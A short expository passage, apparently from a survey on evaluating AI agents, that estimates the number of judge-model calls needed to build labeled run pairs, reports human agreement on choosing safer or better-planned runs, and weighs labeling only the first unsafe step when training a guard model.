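Comparisons add up too. MOSAIC's judge, for example, reads each run three times. For building a set of labeled pairs, Wang and colleagues estimate the number of calls to judge models as

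$$S\,(N J + P K)$$

where $S$ is the number of tasks, $N$ is the number of runs per task, $J$ is the number of judges that score each run, $P$ is the number of pairs per task, and $K$ is the number of judges that check each pair. With 1,000 tasks, eight runs per task, three judges, four pairs and one check, this comes to 28,000 calls for at most 4,000 pairs. Extra reviews of cases where the judges disagree would add to the total.

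People can label whole runs fairly consistently, at least when the runs are short. Two people independently chose the better run in each of 291 pairs from the benchmark. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for safety and 0.71 for planning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the safety pairs had a median of only four turns, and the researchers had already discarded ambiguous cases, so agreement on full-length agent runs could be much lower.

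Labeling only the first unsafe reply or step takes less work, because the judge can stop reading there. In *CompanionSafe*, a guard trained on such labels raised fewer false alarms than one trained on full conversations. But the judge still has to find the right step, and these labels don't reward a policy for recovering after its first mistake.
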